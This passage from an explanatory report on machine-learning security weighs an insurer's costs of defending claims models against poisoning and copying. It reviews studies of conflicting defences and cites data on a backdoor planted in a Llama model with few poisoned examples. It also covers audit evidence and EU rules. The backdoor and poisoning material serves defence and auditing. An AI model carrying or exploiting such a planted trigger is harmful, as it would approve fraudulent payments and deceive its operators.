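The total cost is $132,000 a year. If attackers don't adapt, the review prevents $90,000 of fraud, which leaves $42,000 uncovered. The package therefore pays for itself only if reducing poisoning and copying is worth at least $42,000 a year to the insurer.

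The review saves $42,000 more than it costs, so the insurer should keep it whatever it decides about the other two measures. Those cost $84,000 together and are worth adding only if their own benefits cover that amount. If they saved only $50,000, the whole package would still come out $8,000 ahead, but the insurer would save more with the review alone.

Whether the rules are worth $84,000 depends mostly on how much poisoning they prevent, since few rivals are likely to copy a claims model. One garage with a working backdoor could collect $150,000 a year, by the earlier estimate. Dropping the unverified photographs would pay for itself if it prevented one backdoor about every six years, while the garage checks would have to prevent one every two and a half years. Nobody knows how often garages try this, and dropping photographs would not stop a backdoor triggered by a phrase in the letters.

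### Which figure changes the verdict

The table shows how the balance changes with the assumptions, before counting any benefit from less poisoning and copying.

| Assumption | Cost | Fraud avoided | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $132,000 | $90,000 | −$42,000 |
| A wrong decision costs $300 instead of $60 | $228,000 | $90,000 | −$138,000 |
| A garage check lasts three years | $92,000 | $90,000 | −$2,000 |
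| 30% of doctored claims succeed instead of 20% | $132,000 | $135,000 | +$3,000 |
| 80% succeed and reviewers still catch 60% of them | $132,000 | $360,000 | +$228,000 |
| 80% succeed and reviewers catch only 10% | $132,000 | $60,000 | −$72,000 |

The verdict is most sensitive to the success rate of doctored claims. With 500 attempts a year, the package breaks even when about 29% of them succeed, not far above the 20% the insurer assumed. But a higher success rate favours the package only if the review still catches enough of the fraud. At an 80% success rate, the review has to catch at least 22%, and attackers who learn to keep their claims out of the doubtful group could push its catch rate below that.

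The $60 figure also needs checking because it assumes that most of the extra errors only delay an honest claim. The earlier break-even calculation for robust models put an ordinary error at $300, and at that price the data rule alone would cost $120,000. Before debating the total, the insurer should therefore measure how often doctored claims succeed, how many of them its handlers catch, and how much a wrong decision costs. It could measure the first two by reviewing some claims at random and planting known false ones.

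### Defences that weaken each other

The sum is also only accurate if each measure works as well alongside the others as it does alone. This is a reasonable assumption for garage checks and human review, which don't change the model's parameters, but defences that change how a model trains often interfere with one another.

Szyller and Asokan (2022), in *Conflicting Interactions Among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, trained over 1,000 image classifiers to measure conflicts between defences. They counted two defences as conflicting if combining them lowered ordinary or robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, or watermark accuracy (the share of watermark images that get their planted label) by more than 30 points. On CIFAR-10, differentially private training cut watermark accuracy from 97% to 12%.

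Adversarial training left the watermark intact, but the watermark lowered robust accuracy from 82% to 65%. The 82% is higher than the best RobustBench model's score under AutoAttack, so the attack in this test was probably mild, and the drop is more informative than either figure.

Adversarial training also defeated *radioactive data*, a method of marking training images so that their owner can detect models trained on them. A seller might mark its photographs to detect unlicensed use, and a customer who uses adversarial training on them would destroy the mark without knowing it.

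Szyller and Asokan looked for weaker settings at which both defences in a pair would still work, and found none worth using. Training the watermark separately from the private data brought its accuracy back up to 67% on CIFAR-10, but left it unclear whether the model kept its privacy guarantee. Dataset inference, an ownership test, still worked with either private or adversarial training, but it could wrongly identify an independent model as a copy if the two had been trained on similar data.

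*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) gives two reasons for such conflicts. A defence may depend on a weakness that the next defence removes, as with watermarks and private training, or the later defence may overwrite changes that the earlier one made. The paper's method, which Asokan's slides also describe, looks for these causes without training any models. Its balanced accuracy is 86% in the paper and 81% in the slides. This is the average of its scores on combinations that conflict and combinations that don't, so guessing would score 50%. The simpler rule that two defences are compatible if they act at different stages, such as before and during training, scored 36%.

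### Side effects on privacy and fairness

A defence can also change a model's exposure to risks it wasn't designed to address, such as *membership inference*, which means working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan (2023) collected published results on such side effects in *SoK*, a systematic review.

| Defence | Can also help with | Can make worse |
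|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | False claims that a model is a copy | Membership inference, reconstruction of training data, copying, accuracy gaps between classes |
| Removing outliers | Adversarial examples | Membership inference for the remaining records, bias against minorities |
| Differential privacy | Some poisoning | Adversarial examples, accuracy gaps between groups |
| Training for equal treatment of groups | Guessing a person's sensitive attributes | Adversarial examples, poisoning, membership inference |
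| Explaining predictions | Spotting bias | Copying, adversarial examples, membership inference |

Duddu and colleagues suspect that overfitting and memorisation cause most of these effects. For example, if an owner deletes the outliers a model has memorised and retrains it, the new model memorises other records, which then become easier to identify. The table gives tendencies, and some results contradict it. One study found that private training can make a model more robust to adversarial examples if the developer chooses the settings well.

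The outlier row matters most for the insurer, because a filter that removes honest but rare claims leaves the model less accurate for the customers who file them. The average error rate would hardly show this, so the insurer should compare error rates by group before and after it introduces a filter.

Private training can have the welcome side effect of weakening a backdoor when few training examples are poisoned. *Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025), a paper on a software library for testing such interactions, reports an experiment with a backdoor planted in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. With 67 poisoned examples among about 67,000, the trigger worked 98.9% of the time. Private training reduced that rate to 2.0% at ε = 1 and 3.6% at ε = 8. With 673 poisoned examples, the trigger still worked about half the time under private training, and with 3,367, private training made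 almost no difference.

The garage that gets 80 padded invoices into the archive is near the low end of that range, so if the insurer fine-tunes its language model privately to protect claimants' letters, it may also weaken the garage's backdoor. The looser setting, ε = 8, lowered accuracy by at most 2.0 points, compared with 7.6 points for the stricter one, and protected almost as well against a small attack. If the tests had used only one amount of poisoned data, private training could have looked either excellent or useless, depending on the amount.

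### Adding a defence to a language model

*One Risk Down, Another Up* (Meng, Cong and colleagues, 2025) reports 166 tests for side effects on 32 language models, each with a defence against one kind of harm, such as unsafe answers, bias or leaks of private data. In 77.1% of the tests, the defence significantly changed another risk, usually for the worse. Some of these side effects appeared only under tests stronger than direct questions, such as data-extraction attacks. An auditor who only asks a model for someone's address could therefore conclude that an update made the model safer when it actually leaks more.

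Owners often add a defence to a model that already has one. Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, measured how much of the first defence's benefit survives. If S is the measured risk, then:

share of the benefit lost = (S after both − S after the first) ÷ (S before either − S after the first)

Researchers tried 144 ordered pairs of defences across six models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters. In 57 cases, the second defence achieved its own aim but weakened the first. This count includes tiny losses, and the team ran each pair only once, so the count doesn't show how common conflicts are in general. But some losses were large and consistent. When the team reduced a model's bias and then trained it to resist harmful requests under attack, the second step undid 30% to 72% of the bias reduction in all six models.

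The order in which defences were applied also mattered. In a small Llama model, a privacy defence undid 31% of the benefit of an earlier safety defence. When the team reversed the order, the safety defence slightly improved privacy. An owner who adds a defence should therefore also retest the earlier ones on the finished model.

### What organisations do

Recent surveys contain more information about incidents than about defences. NCSC-NZ's guidance of March 2026 cites a survey in which most organisations reported harm from AI-related data leaks, and research from 2025 in which several organisations had been victims of data poisoning. The guidance doesn't give the number of organisations in the 2025 research, so the research is evidence that poisoning happens but can't be used to estimate how often.

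*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) summarises earlier studies of the people who build models. These practitioners worry most about poisoning and model theft, while most researchers study adversarial examples. In a 2021 study by Boenisch and colleagues, almost two thirds of practitioners rated security as important or very important, but 24% had never heard of any of the common attacks the researchers listed, including poisoning and evasion. The study predates the widespread use of language models, so awareness has probably risen since.

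Universities teach students little about machine-learning security, which is one reason for inaction. Even practitioners who know about the attacks find it hard to judge how secure their own systems are. Some may also see security as someone else's responsibility. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), a user study, cites a 2023 paper whose title begins "Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy" and which examines what keeps companies from deploying defences.

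The claims example also suggests a financial reason for delay. The $132,000 would appear in a budget, while much of the benefit would come from preventing fraud that the insurer would never have noticed. A manager who compares the two on paper will tend to put the decision off.

### What an auditor should ask for

A written policy doesn't prove that anyone follows it, so an auditor should mostly ask for records. NCSC-NZ recommends keeping an *AI bill of materials*, which lists a system's components, such as its models and datasets. It also gives a key question for each risk, for example, how the owner knows that nobody has tampered with a model. The table applies this approach to the insurer.

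| Rule | Evidence to ask for | Tests to repeat after retraining | What an incident drill should show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Bill of materials, provenance entries for randomly chosen claims, number of training claims from each garage | Accuracy on trusted claims for each customer group, comparison with models trained without some garages, backdoor scan | Staff can find one garage's claims, the models trained on them and the payments those models approved |
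| Access | List of accounts and what each can see, proof that former partners' accounts are closed, flags with their outcomes and appeals | Attempts to copy the model and to extract claim letters | Staff can suspend a stolen account and trace its queries without shutting out other garages |
| Predictions | List of actions that each output can trigger, log of rejected outputs, reviewers' catch rate on planted false claims | Attacks designed for the current defences, using new photographs and letters | Staff can stop automatic payments and process urgent claims by hand |

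The auditor should choose the samples, because the insurer might otherwise present its tidiest files. The sample size limits what the auditor can conclude. If 60 randomly chosen claims all have complete provenance entries, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than about 5% of the archive lacks them.

Some of the best evidence that a control works is a record of it stopping something. If the check at the start of training has never stopped a run, the auditor can ask the insurer to alter one record in a test copy of the database and start a run, which should abort. A year's log with no rejected outputs may mean that the payment program accepts everything.

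The insurer retrains every month, and running all these tests each time would be expensive. It could measure accuracy and scan for backdoors every month, and run the full set whenever it changes the base model, a data source or a defence. Each full round should repeat the previous round's attacks, so that the results are comparable, and add some new ones.

For the drill, the auditor might announce that a particular garage has been poisoning the archive for eight months. The insurer makes about 110 automatic payments a day, worth up to roughly $220,000 in total, so stopping them quickly matters. Staff should load an earlier model from the registry and run it on real claims, because a backup that nobody has ever restored may not work. They should also contact the language model's supplier to find out whether anyone answers. The auditor should record how long each step takes and which steps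 depend on one employee.

*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) has a longer list of questions, written for employers who have to comply with the EU's AI Act. An insurer could use three of them unchanged: whether a company runs automated penetration tests for weaknesses specific to AI, whether it would collect logs and data securely after a poisoning, and how its contracts cover the security of models it gets from others.

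### Laws and standards

Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of high-risk systems. Where appropriate, these systems must have technical measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article sets no minimum for robust accuracy and no maximum for poisoned data. Providers also have some discretion over which measures are appropriate, so they will need records of why they chose some and rejected others.

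The Act is binding law, but as of December 2026 its duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. An amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

The insurer's system probably isn't high-risk. The only insurance systems the Act lists as high-risk are those that assess risk or set prices for individuals' life and health cover, and the insurer's models check car claims for fraud. If the insurer later used the same models to price health policies, it would have to comply with Article 15.

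The standards are voluntary for a private company. ETSI EN 304 223, a European standard, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. A customer can make it binding on a supplier by writing it into the contract, and the insurer could reasonably demand this when it next buys a language model.

NIST's attack taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, imposes no duties and is mainly useful as a shared vocabulary. NCSC-NZ lists the taxonomy's codes beside its key questions where they apply, so an auditor can match a supplier's test report to the risks it covers. NIST's control overlays adapt its general catalogue of security controls to AI systems. US federal agencies must use that catalogue, but both the catalogue and the overlays are voluntary for a private insurer.

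If the insurer operates in the EU, data protection law already requires it to secure the personal details in its claim letters, whether or not its models count as high-risk.
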